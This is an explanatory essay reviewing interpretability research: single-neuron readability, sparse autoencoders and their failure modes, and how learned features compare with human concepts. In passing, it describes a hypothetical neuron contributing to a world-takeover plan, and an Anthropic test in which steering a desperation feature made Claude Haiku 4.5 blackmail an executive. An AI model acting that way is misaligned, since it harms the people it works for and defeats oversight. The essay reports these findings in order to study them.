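The essay caused a lot of excitement, and one OpenAI employee expected people to remember it as a major moment in scientific history. Specialists were less enthusiastic. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who noticed that interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, were calling the essay merely "fine". Mowshowitz himself thinks it is solid work but overstated in some ways, and that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

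*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, gives two harsher verdicts. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because researchers can label a neuron by knowing roughly when it is active, without knowing how the network computes its value or uses the result.

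Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, replied with a parable. Mowshowitz interprets him as slightly less pessimistic than before. Cammarata published a follow-up after the online discussion, then made the revision about cats and cars.

Nanda's other objection is that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they have found everything. Hindustan Times illustrates this with a neuron for pointed objects that contributes to a plan for taking over the world only when a neuron for socks is also active. Labeling each neuron accurately would not reveal the plan. The objection also applies to weak responses, since the label "boats" would leave out most of what the invented boat neuron does.

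### Whether weak responses matter

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, tests this directly in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model is a mixture of experts. Its neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a component called a router sends each word fragment to a few of them. For each fragment, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

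Weak activations therefore contribute little on average, but they could still matter in rare cases. If removing them doubled the error on one document in a thousand and changed nothing else, the average error would rise by only about 0.1%. The test also ranks neurons against one another at a given moment, so an activation that is weak for one neuron could still be among the strongest in its layer.

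Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons have most of their influence when their values are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. That range is broad enough to include text on other subjects. For the boat neuron, the top 3% would be 30 fragments, and only 10 of them are about boats.

The researchers traced which earlier components drive a neuron and how later ones use its output, rather than asking whether the texts that activate it resemble each other. They grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" with different computational functions. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For instance, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

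AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions. A judge model could use them to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted values simulated from its description, they repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair, counting only strong activations. The descriptions could also be used to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion word fragments.

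These tests are stronger evidence than the audit because a vague description would have trouble passing all of them. The 95% accuracy result is the least demanding. If a neuron is strongly active in 1% of passages, and the judge is wrong about 5% of both the active and the inactive ones, then out of 10,000 passages the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495. Only about one in six flagged passages would strongly activate the neuron.

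In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters asks which texts the results depend on. Descriptions that work on ordinary documents may fail on unusual ones, and safety researchers want to understand networks partly because networks behave unexpectedly in new situations. The post proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and on patterns a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

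### How many neurons one prediction needs

The finding that removing weak activations raises error only slightly came from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each word fragment. The share of neurons needed fell with model size in all four families of ordinary, non-expert models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

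Even if all those neurons have clear labels, an explanation of how the model predicted one fragment of a word would have 286,000 entries. Keeping the strongest activations is a crude way to choose neurons, and an explanation of one behaviour may need far fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse an account of a model's computations as the main alternative, the directions learned by sparse autoencoders.

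The study also suggests that neurons in mixture-of-experts models can seem more selective than they are. In two such models, expert neurons responded to a narrow range of fragments mostly because the router had already grouped similar fragments together. The researchers have not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the router depends much less on what the fragment is. They also plan a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

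### What a neuron adds to the output

All the counts so far depend largely on what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what a neuron outputs. An active neuron in a language model adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the running total that later layers read. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

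One neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" both when the topic is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to both computer security and the Bible, and an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention the name, but its output has a single function. That function may not match a human concept, because people would group the program with the evangelist only by their shared name.

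The 1% figure concerns what a neuron contributes on one occasion, so a neuron that contributes unrelated things on different occasions need not affect it. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with the share of poles that have more than one function.

Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons tend to represent concepts related to the fact. Hinton's 1986 networks also spread concepts across many units and had individual units with meanings people could name.

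### Readable neurons and human concepts

If Cammarata is right, neurons are readable, but their features may still differ from the ones people would have listed. Anyone can understand "V shape", for example, but someone listing concepts for an image classifier would probably write down "cat" and "car" and never think of a pose that the two share. Network dissection would then match the neuron to one of those labels with a low overlap, because the list lacked the right concept. This may explain some of the poor matches that Freiesleben found unconvincing.

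Some neurons in language models need longer descriptions. In another passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata describes a neuron for the feeling of righteousness when a cheap purchase turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. He says that neurons for such feelings and social cues are among the most common he has found. People recognise the feeling immediately, but English has no word for it. Such neurons are unnamed or unwieldy features, as the third view predicts, but they don't support its stronger claim that some features are beyond human understanding. They also fit the second view's prediction that networks learn things people can understand, with the usual complication that this network learned from human writing.

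The first view's practical worry still applies, because someone who needs a particular concept may not find a suitable neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons for detecting harmful text based on what activates them and what they add to the output. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. People decide what counts as harmful, and nothing in the models' training required any single neuron to match their definition.

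## Whether sparse autoencoders recover the network's own concepts

When Cammarata defended single neurons, many interpretability researchers had already been studying directions instead for about three years because of superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for the directions of a layer's features using only the activation vectors, without concept labels. Researchers disagree about whether the directions it finds are the network's own or partly a product of the method.

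### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activation vectors of a larger one. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of numbers, one for each latent:

$$z_i = \text{ReLU}(u_i \cdot h + b_i).$$

Its decoder then rebuilds the activation vector by adding up one learned direction $d_i$ per latent, each multiplied by that latent's value:

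$$\hat{h} = c + \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

Training adjusts both halves to minimise

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert d_i \rVert\Big].$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active latents, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct each vector from only a few of them. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because the SAE could otherwise reduce it without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking $z_i$ and lengthening $d_i$ to match. Some newer designs, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents for each input.

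In the pentagon network, five features with directions $w_i$ shared two units. An SAE with $u_i = 1.447w_i$, $b_i = -0.447$ and $d_i = w_i$ would separate them when one feature is fully on and the rest are off. If feature 1 is on, latent 1 is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1, and the neighbouring latents are 1.447 × 0.309 − 0.447 = 0. However, an SAE would have to learn the directions from the two-number vectors alone, whereas the toy network learned from the features' true values.

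Researchers name the latents after training, as they do neurons, by looking at the texts that activate each one most strongly. This method can produce names even for random directions. Shi and colleagues' survey of superposition describes an experiment on the language model BERT, in which people looked for patterns in the sentences that scored highest along various directions. They found a pattern for 82% of random directions and 80% of the model's own units, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences.

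### Latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

The strongest early evidence for SAEs came from Anthropic. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active for each word fragment, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, only about 12 million of the 34 million latents activated in a sample of 10 million fragments.

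One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and Greek text, and in photographs, although the SAE had learned only from text. To check the names of this latent and three others, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activating passages fitted each name. Passages that activated a latent strongly nearly always fitted its name, but weaker activations were less specific, and for the bridge latent they included passages about other monuments.

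They tested a latent for errors in computer code more thoroughly. It responded to the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in three programming languages, so it wasn't specific to one language. It didn't respond to the same misspelling in ordinary English, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It also responded to division by zero, which involves no misspelling.

Templeton and colleagues then steered the model by fixing a latent at a chosen value regardless of the input. When they set the code-error latent to three times its normal maximum, Claude predicted an error message for correct code. When they set it to a large negative value, Claude predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault. Another latent responded to functions that add numbers, including those that only call another function that adds. When the researchers raised this latent's value while Claude processed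 code that multiplied 1 by 2, Claude answered 3 and said that the function returned a sum.

These latents meet both of Freiesleben's conditions for representing a concept. But the researchers chose them partly because they were easy to interpret, and setting a latent to several times its normal maximum may have different effects from the latent at ordinary strength. Switching a latent off avoids the second problem. Templeton and colleagues did this with a text that quoted John as wanting to be alone and then broke off at "John feels". A latent for wanting to be alone and a latent for sadness contributed more than any other active latents to favoring "sad" over "happy" as the next word.

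The dictionary was also incomplete. Claude could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The researchers estimated that an SAE would need about a billion working latents to include a concept that appears once in a billion word fragments.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* provides good evidence that people can describe many latents and that Claude's output depends on some of them. Whether a second SAE would contain the same latents is a separate question. Later experiments found latents that meet only one of these three criteria.

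### Different dictionaries from the same data

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents one to one to maximize the similarity of their directions. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Smaller SAEs trained on a smaller model shared 42%, and about 35% of one SAE's latents appeared in none of eight others.

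Latents that appeared in only one SAE tended to have worse descriptions, but some were easy to describe, such as one that activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An easily described latent can therefore still depend on the SAE's random initialization.

The overlap fell as SAEs got larger and rose with longer training, and it was higher for SAEs with the ReLU and penalty described above than for TopK SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared two ReLU SAEs with only 3,072 latents each. Shi and colleagues report that 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other, though by a looser criterion that compared only decoder directions and allowed several latents to share a match.

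Dictionaries also change with size. The smallest SAE trained on Claude had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. This is called feature splitting, and it could be harmless, as when a larger map shows more streets. Leask and colleagues asked whether, at some size, the dictionary becomes complete and its latents can't be divided further.

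Researchers tested whether smaller sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were complete by moving latents into them from larger ones. Latents unlike any in the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstructions, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. One such latent responded to the phrase "make sure".

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could be divided by training a second SAE on the first one's 49,152 decoder directions, one for each latent. The second SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. When a language model was given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

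The second dictionary explained 55% of the variance in the SAE's directions, leaving nearly half of the variation among latents unexplained. The test also examined those directions rather than the behaviour of GPT-2, the model under study. It casts doubt on whether "Einstein" is a basic unit, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 represents Einstein by combining those parts.

### What the penalty rewards

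Some of these problems follow from the training objective. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction of length 1, all at right angles. An SAE with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, represents a blue square by setting two latents to 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. An SAE with nine latents, one for each combination, sets only its "blue square" latent to $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly. Training therefore favours the nine combinations, even if the network always handles colour and shape separately.

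The penalty can also leave gaps in a latent's activity. Let $w_1$ be a network's direction for "starts with S" and $w_2$ its direction for the particular word "short", again at right angles and of length 1. An SAE could learn one latent for each. Alternatively, it could learn

$$z_1 = \text{ReLU}(w_1 \cdot h - w_2 \cdot h), \qquad z_2 = \text{ReLU}(w_2 \cdot h),$$

with decoder directions $d_1 = w_1$ and $d_2 = w_1 + w_2$.

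| Word | Activation vector | Separate latents | Penalty | Alternative latents | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun | $w_1$ | (1, 0) | $\lambda$ | (1, 0) | $\lambda$ |
| short | $w_1 + w_2$ | (1, 1) | $2\lambda$ | (0, 1) | $1.41\lambda$ |
| tall | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every word exactly, but the alternative has the lower penalty. Its first latent responds to "sun" and other words that start with S, but not to "short", because the latent for "short" now also encodes that the word starts with S, an effect called feature absorption. The example adapts a proof by Chanin and colleagues that Shi and colleagues present in their survey.

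Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in Google's Gemma-2-2B. One latent tracked words starting with S fairly well but did not activate on "short"; a latent specific to that word activated instead. When they switched off the "short" latent, the model's score for the correct first letter fell by more than 6 relative to the other letters, which cuts its odds against a typical wrong letter about 400-fold. No other latent had an effect larger than 0.5. This is one well-documented case in one spelling task, and their estimates of how common absorption is depend on thresholds they set by hand.

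Absorption is hard to notice because the examples that activate the latent most strongly all fit its name. A latent for dark wings could respond only to dark-winged birds, but anyone who relied on it to detect dark wings would miss every crow if another latent responded to crows instead.

### Dictionaries held near random directions

Good scores on the standard tests may not mean that an SAE has found the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When every direction was equally common, one popular design explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is likely in real networks,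 TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs tested recovered 7 to 9%, mostly those that occurred most often.

The researchers then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while restricting what they could learn. In one version, the decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. In others, either the decoder or the encoder directions stayed fixed at random values. The rows below come from two SAE designs. "Causal editing" measures whether changing a few latents can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan while still associating the city with French.

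| | Fully trained | Decoder kept near random start | Decoder fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Descriptions of the latents predicted their activation almost as well for the SAE kept near its random start as for the trained SAE. A language model used each description to judge which passages would activate the latent, and was right 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 88% for the other.

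However, the restriction still allows a great deal of learning. Gemma's activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions usually have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach about 0.6 with almost any feature. The SAEs with fully random directions did clearly worse in both rows of the table, even though they could still learn when each latent should be active.

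Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on SAEs, which seems right. Even when the encoder was fixed at random values, about 30% of latents had descriptions that scored above 70%, so a good description is weak evidence that an SAE has learned one of the network's features.

### Tests that random controls fail

Other tests do separate trained dictionaries from random ones. The clearest uses a task that *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) examines in GPT-2 Small. In a sentence where Mary and John go out and John then gives a drink to someone, the model should predict "Mary" as the recipient. The test measures whether changing a few latents has the same effect as giving the model a different sentence. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries with fixed random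 decoders did much worse on this test than trained ones.

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE latents to match related items in fields such as formal mathematics, computer code and biomedicine. A trained SAE beat a random dictionary of the same size in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. The random dictionary is easier to beat than Korznikov and colleagues' restricted SAEs, because its encoder was not trained. Successful matching also shows only that the latents preserve useful distinctions, which they could do without being the network's own units.

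A third kind of control keeps the SAE's training but gives the network random weights. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) tried this with a model that had learned chess from game records. They reconstructed the board from SAE latents with a score of 0.85 out of 1 for the trained model, compared with 0.01 for the random one. Linear probes trained on labels scored 0.98, so the SAE latents captured much of the board but not all of it.

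### Stable latents and shared planes

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied what the latents that vary between runs do. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starts and checked how often each latent reappeared. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

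Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers removed more of the unstable latents because these are active less often. Descriptions of unstable latents were also more likely to mention fragments of words, while stable latents more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

The directions of unstable latents lay in much the same region of activation space from one run to the next, so these latents weren't simply noise. The rotated bird layer helps explain how the latents could still differ between runs. Two SAEs can recover the same plane but have different axes within it, so that no latent in one matches a latent in the other.

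Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the instability with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that sharing a plane is enough to cause instability, but it may not cause all of the instability in real networks.

These results make Paulo and Belrose's 30% figure less damaging, since the latents that change between runs may each contribute little. But the problem remains for anyone who wants to interpret a particular latent. The results also offer a useful check. When the researchers gave GPT-2 random weights, SAEs trained on it had few stable latents, though automated descriptions of those latents could still score well.

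### Concepts that need several directions

An SAE assumes that each feature is a single direction with a strength. Some concepts don't fit that format. Shi and colleagues describe work by Engels and colleagues, who found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. In an idealised version with Monday as day 0, day $k$ is at

$$\big(\cos(360°k/7),\ \sin(360°k/7)\big),$$

and moving forward two days is a rotation of about 103°. The first coordinate has the same value for Tuesday and Sunday, so nobody could read the day from it alone.

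The circle lies in a plane, but two latents can't represent all of it because their values are never negative. Four latents could, if they pointed right, left, up and down. The penalty for Tuesday would then be about $1.41\lambda$, compared with only $\lambda$ if each day had its own latent. The penalty therefore favours seven latents, each with an accurate name. Someone reading the list would see the days of the week but miss the cycle that connects them.

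It is less certain whether the models compute with the circle. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, copying only the circular part of the activations from one prompt to another had most of the effect of copying the whole layer. GPT-2 Small also has clean circles, yet it correctly answered only 8 of 49 prompts about days. A circle could also be a by-product of squeezing several correlated one-dimensional features into a small space.

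The evidence is better for a curved representation that Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found in a task that involves counting characters. As the count rises, the activation vector moves along a curve, which the model transforms as part of its calculation. An SAE breaks the curve into pieces, and each latent is active over a limited range of counts. Each piece could have an accurate description without any one of them representing the count.

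### Descriptions and what the network uses

SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction, so latents can represent variation that doesn't affect the network's output. Shi and colleagues cite a case where, at one place in a language model, the direction along which activations varied most had no effect on the output after the first position in the text. A standard SAE still used 593 latents to represent it, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two.

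Two latents with nearly the same description can also do different things. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reconstructs what layers compute rather than what they contain. When a model read a question about the colour of grass, two latents for "green" were active. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second latent was connected to later latents for the numerical colour codes used on web pages. When the model was asked for the code for green, suppressing this latent made it give the code for blue.

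They collected ten groups of similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to guess which feature in each group would change the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only each feature's strongest examples. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also saw the words each feature promoted and the later features it connected to. Ten groups is a small sample, but Claude did barely better than chance with the strongest examples alone, which are what researchers normally use to name a feature.

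Anthropic found a similar difference among features for desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using the blackmail scenario from the emotion study. Strengthening one of them made the model blackmail the executive. The others had no effect when strengthened, and were connected to later features for talking about desperation.

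## How far labelled human concepts and learned features overlap

Naming an SAE's latents after training depends heavily on the namer's judgement. Researchers can also start with a vocabulary of concepts that people supplied and measure how much of it appears in the features that a network or an SAE learned.

### Concept cones

Rocchi and colleagues did this by training a concept bottleneck model and an SAE on the same layer of an image network. Each gives a list of directions $d_1, \dots, d_n$. The concept cone of such a list contains every vector that can be built from those directions using weights that are zero or positive:

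$$C = \{a_1d_1 + a_2d_2 + \dots + a_nd_n : a_i \geq 0\}.$$

An SAE's latents are never negative, so its reconstructions lie in a cone of this kind, apart from the decoder's constant. A bottleneck model gives each concept a direction $w_i$ and scores the concept by squashing $w_i \cdot h$ plus a constant to between 0 and 1. These scores are never negative either, so Rocchi and colleagues treat the directions $w_i$ as generating a cone too.

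Suppose the bottleneck model has one direction, (1, 0), for "dark wings". The SAE has two latents, with directions 30° above and below it: (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Adding 0.58 of each gives (1, 0), so the SAE's cone contains the labelled one, although neither latent points along "dark wings". If the latents were 80° above and below instead, adding 2.9 of each would also give (1, 0). The SAE's cone would still contain the labelled one, even though both latents would be nearly at right angles to "dark wings".

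Coverage measures how close a cone comes to containing the labelled directions. For each $w_i$, find the nearest vector $\hat{w}_i$ in the SAE's cone, and then compute

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert \hat{w}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert w_i \rVert^2}.$$

In the example, (1, 0) has a coverage of 1. A labelled direction at 60° would lie 30° outside the first cone and have a coverage of cos² 30° = 0.75. In practice, the search for $\hat{w}_i$ also penalises large weights. Coverage doesn't measure whether any single latent matches a concept, so Rocchi and colleagues added two measures of alignment. For geometric alignment, they find the labelled direction most similar to each latent's direction and average the correlations. For activation alignment, they do the same with the latents' values on a set of images.

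### What the cones contain

In the first check, untrained SAEs with random directions had higher coverage than trained ones. For a ResNet-50 network and 168 labelled bird attributes, coverage was 0.65 for the untrained SAE and 0.25 for the trained one. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the figures were 0.87 and 0.17. Rocchi and colleagues explain that random directions are more spread out and so generate a larger cone.

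That cone can be very large. Four random directions in a plane have an even chance of surrounding the origin, and if they do, their cone is the whole plane. Wendel proved in 1962 that the chance is the same for $2n$ random directions in $n$ dimensions, and these SAEs had exactly twice as many latents as the layer had units. With that many latents, the cone could easily contain a concept by chance.

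The trained SAE scored higher than the random SAE on the average of the two alignment measures, with 0.083 against 0.060 for birds and 0.208 against 0.101 for ImageNet. These scores are low partly because they average over every latent. With 4,096 latents and 168 attributes, an SAE with a perfect latent for each attribute would still score badly if its other latents represented something else. Finding the best latent for each attribute would show more directly how well the features match human concepts.

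The next table shows how the results for ResNet-50 changed with the size of the dictionary.

| Latents per unit of the layer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds: coverage | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Birds: geometric alignment | 0.087 | 0.075 | 0.074 | 0.071 |
| Birds: activation alignment | 0.055 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.041 |
| ImageNet: coverage | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet: geometric alignment | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.124 | 0.117 |
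| ImageNet: activation alignment | 0.207 | 0.165 | 0.151 | 0.117 |

Rocchi and colleagues recommend about two latents per unit and write that coverage levels off beyond that, but most of the increase in their figures comes above two latents per unit. This increase may not mean that larger dictionaries find more human concepts, since a longer list of directions tends to generate a larger cone whatever the directions are.

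Sparsity involves a similar trade-off. On the bird photographs, with four latents per unit, raising the share of latents that could be active at once from 0.12% to 10% increased coverage from 0.15 to 0.84 but lowered geometric alignment from 0.074 to 0.062. The denser SAEs could reconstruct more of the labelled directions, but their individual latents resembled those directions less.

Replacing the bottleneck model with a random one gives better evidence of real overlap. The trained SAE's coverage fell from 0.25 to 0.10, so its cone fits the bird attributes better than it fits arbitrary directions. Some of that advantage may arise because labelled directions tend to lie where activations vary, and any dictionary fitted to activations will concentrate there. The ImageNet results are weaker evidence about human concepts, because an automated pipeline built on a vision-language model annotated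 the concepts.

Coverage can also be low when an SAE has learned exactly what each concept contributes to a layer, as the free bird layer shows. A bottleneck model's directions read concepts from a layer, whereas an SAE's decoder directions add them to it. The direction for reading dark wings from the free layer was (½, −½, ½), but dark wings contributed (1, 0, 1). Suppose an SAE learned exactly what all three concepts contribute: (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0). No sum of these directions with positive weights has a negative coordinate, so the reading direction lies outside the cone. Coverage would be only 0.67 for all three concepts.

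### Whether the two methods differ in kind

Rocchi and colleagues conclude that supervised and unsupervised methods differ in how they select a cone, not in kind. Sharing this geometry is a weak similarity, since any list of directions generates a cone, even a random one. The cone also doesn't show which label belongs to which direction. If someone swapped the labels "dark wings" and "hooked beak" throughout the training data, a bottleneck model would learn the same two directions in the opposite order. Its cone would be unchanged, but every prediction of "dark wings" would be about beaks. The swap would not affect the SAE, because it trains without the labels.

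Only the bottleneck model's training depends on what a word means, and the containment test relies on this because it uses the bottleneck model as its reference. Rocchi and colleagues call it a partial reference, shaped by people's choices and biases. The common description is useful for comparing layers mathematically, but whether unit 1 means "bone spur" depends on how the method selected its directions.

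### A missing concept that changes the others

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) object in *Concept frustration* that the cone comparison uses plain geometry, which ignores whether a direction matters for the task. They also argue that a concept missing from the human list can distort the relations between the concepts on it.

Their example is a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, the two distances add up to π Earth radii, so getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. At a depth of $d$ Earth radii, the distances measured along a sphere at that depth add up to $\pi(1-d)$. Someone at the equator who descends halfway to the centre therefore gets closer to both poles, from 1.57 to 0.79 Earth radii each. The traveller can't make sense of this without the concept of depth.

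To detect such cases, give each pair of concepts a plus sign if they tend to rise together and a minus sign if one tends to fall as the other rises. Both distances fall with depth, which would suggest that they rise and fall together, but in fact they oppose each other. Parisini and colleagues call a triplet frustrated when

$$\text{sign}(s_{12}) \neq \text{sign}(s_{13}\,s_{23}),$$

where $s_{12}$ is the similarity between the two known concepts, and $s_{13}$ and $s_{23}$ are their similarities to the third. For the poles, the left side is minus and the right side is plus. The term comes from the physics of magnets, where three neighbouring atoms cannot all point in opposite directions. "Contradiction", which the paper also uses, is too strong a word. Three quantities can all have correlations of −0.3 with one another without any inconsistency. The pattern is better understood as a hint that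 something is missing from the list.

In a trained network, the known concepts are the directions of a bottleneck model, and the candidates for the third concept are the latents of an SAE. The frustration score for each pair of known concepts is $|s_{13}s_{23}|$, computed for the latent that most strongly violates the sign condition.

The similarities give more weight to directions that affect the answer. Suppose an answer depends only on the first of two coordinates. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their plain similarity is 0, but a step along either one has the same effect on the answer, so their weighted similarity is 1. In general, the weighted product of a concept direction $q$ and a latent's direction $d$ is

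$$q^\top F d, \qquad F = \text{average of } p(1-p)\,gg^\top.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of "yes" given by a separate network trained on the task, and $g$ is the gradient of that network's score, the direction in which the score rises fastest. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p = 1/2$. The average is needed because a single activation vector gives only one direction $g$, and no triplet can be frustrated along one direction.

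Parisini and colleagues tested the score with 50 simulations of a round world and 50 of a flat one. In the flat world, depth doesn't affect the distances to the poles. The task was to work out from 64 noisy numbers whether a treasure lay within a fixed distance. The bottleneck model learned only the two polar distances. The weighted score averaged 0.198 in the round world and 0.126 in the flat one (p = 0.0054). The plain version's averages, 0.045 and 0.049, did not differ significantly (p = 0.118).

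The weighted score seems to detect something that plain geometry misses. But it was well above zero in the flat world, where theory predicts no frustration, so a single score is hard to interpret without a comparison. The researchers tried five definitions of "undecided" and kept the one that gave the strongest result, so the p-value somewhat overstates the evidence, though the difference had the same direction under all five.

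They then tried two tasks on real data. The first task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, with positive and negative sentiment as the known concepts. The omitted concept was the intensity of the sentiment, which rises with both even though they oppose each other. The second task was to tell gulls from terns in 887 photographs. White upperparts and a gull-like shape tended to occur together, but the omitted concept, a solid wing pattern, was more common with white upperparts and less common with a gull-like shape.

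| | Headlines: two concepts | Headlines: three | Birds: two concepts | Birds: three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frustration between the first two | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.068 | 0.006 |
| Accuracy | 72.8% | 80.5% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

Adding the third concept changed the directions the model learned for the first two, so they clashed less with the same SAE. The evidence is weak. Both reductions in frustration had p = 0.0488, from ten overlapping splits of the data, and neither gain in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.058 and 0.097). The experiment also lacked a comparison with a third concept that fitted in with the other two, which might have had a similar effect.

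In both tasks, the researchers already knew which concept was missing. Nobody has yet shown that the score can identify a concept no one had thought of, which would help people find the unnamed features most worth naming.

### Which picture is the odd one out?

Psychologists compare people's concepts without asking for definitions or labels by showing them three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. Researchers can run the same test on a network by finding the two pictures with the most similar activation vectors and treating the third as the odd one out. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but for most vision models the odd one out is the cat, because the models rely more on superficial features such as texture and background colour.

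*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that larger models classified ImageNet photographs more accurately without consistently matching human choices more often. But a linear transformation fitted to human choices raised agreement substantially, even for new pictures. Since a linear transformation can't add information, the networks must already have contained much of the information people use, but weighted it differently.

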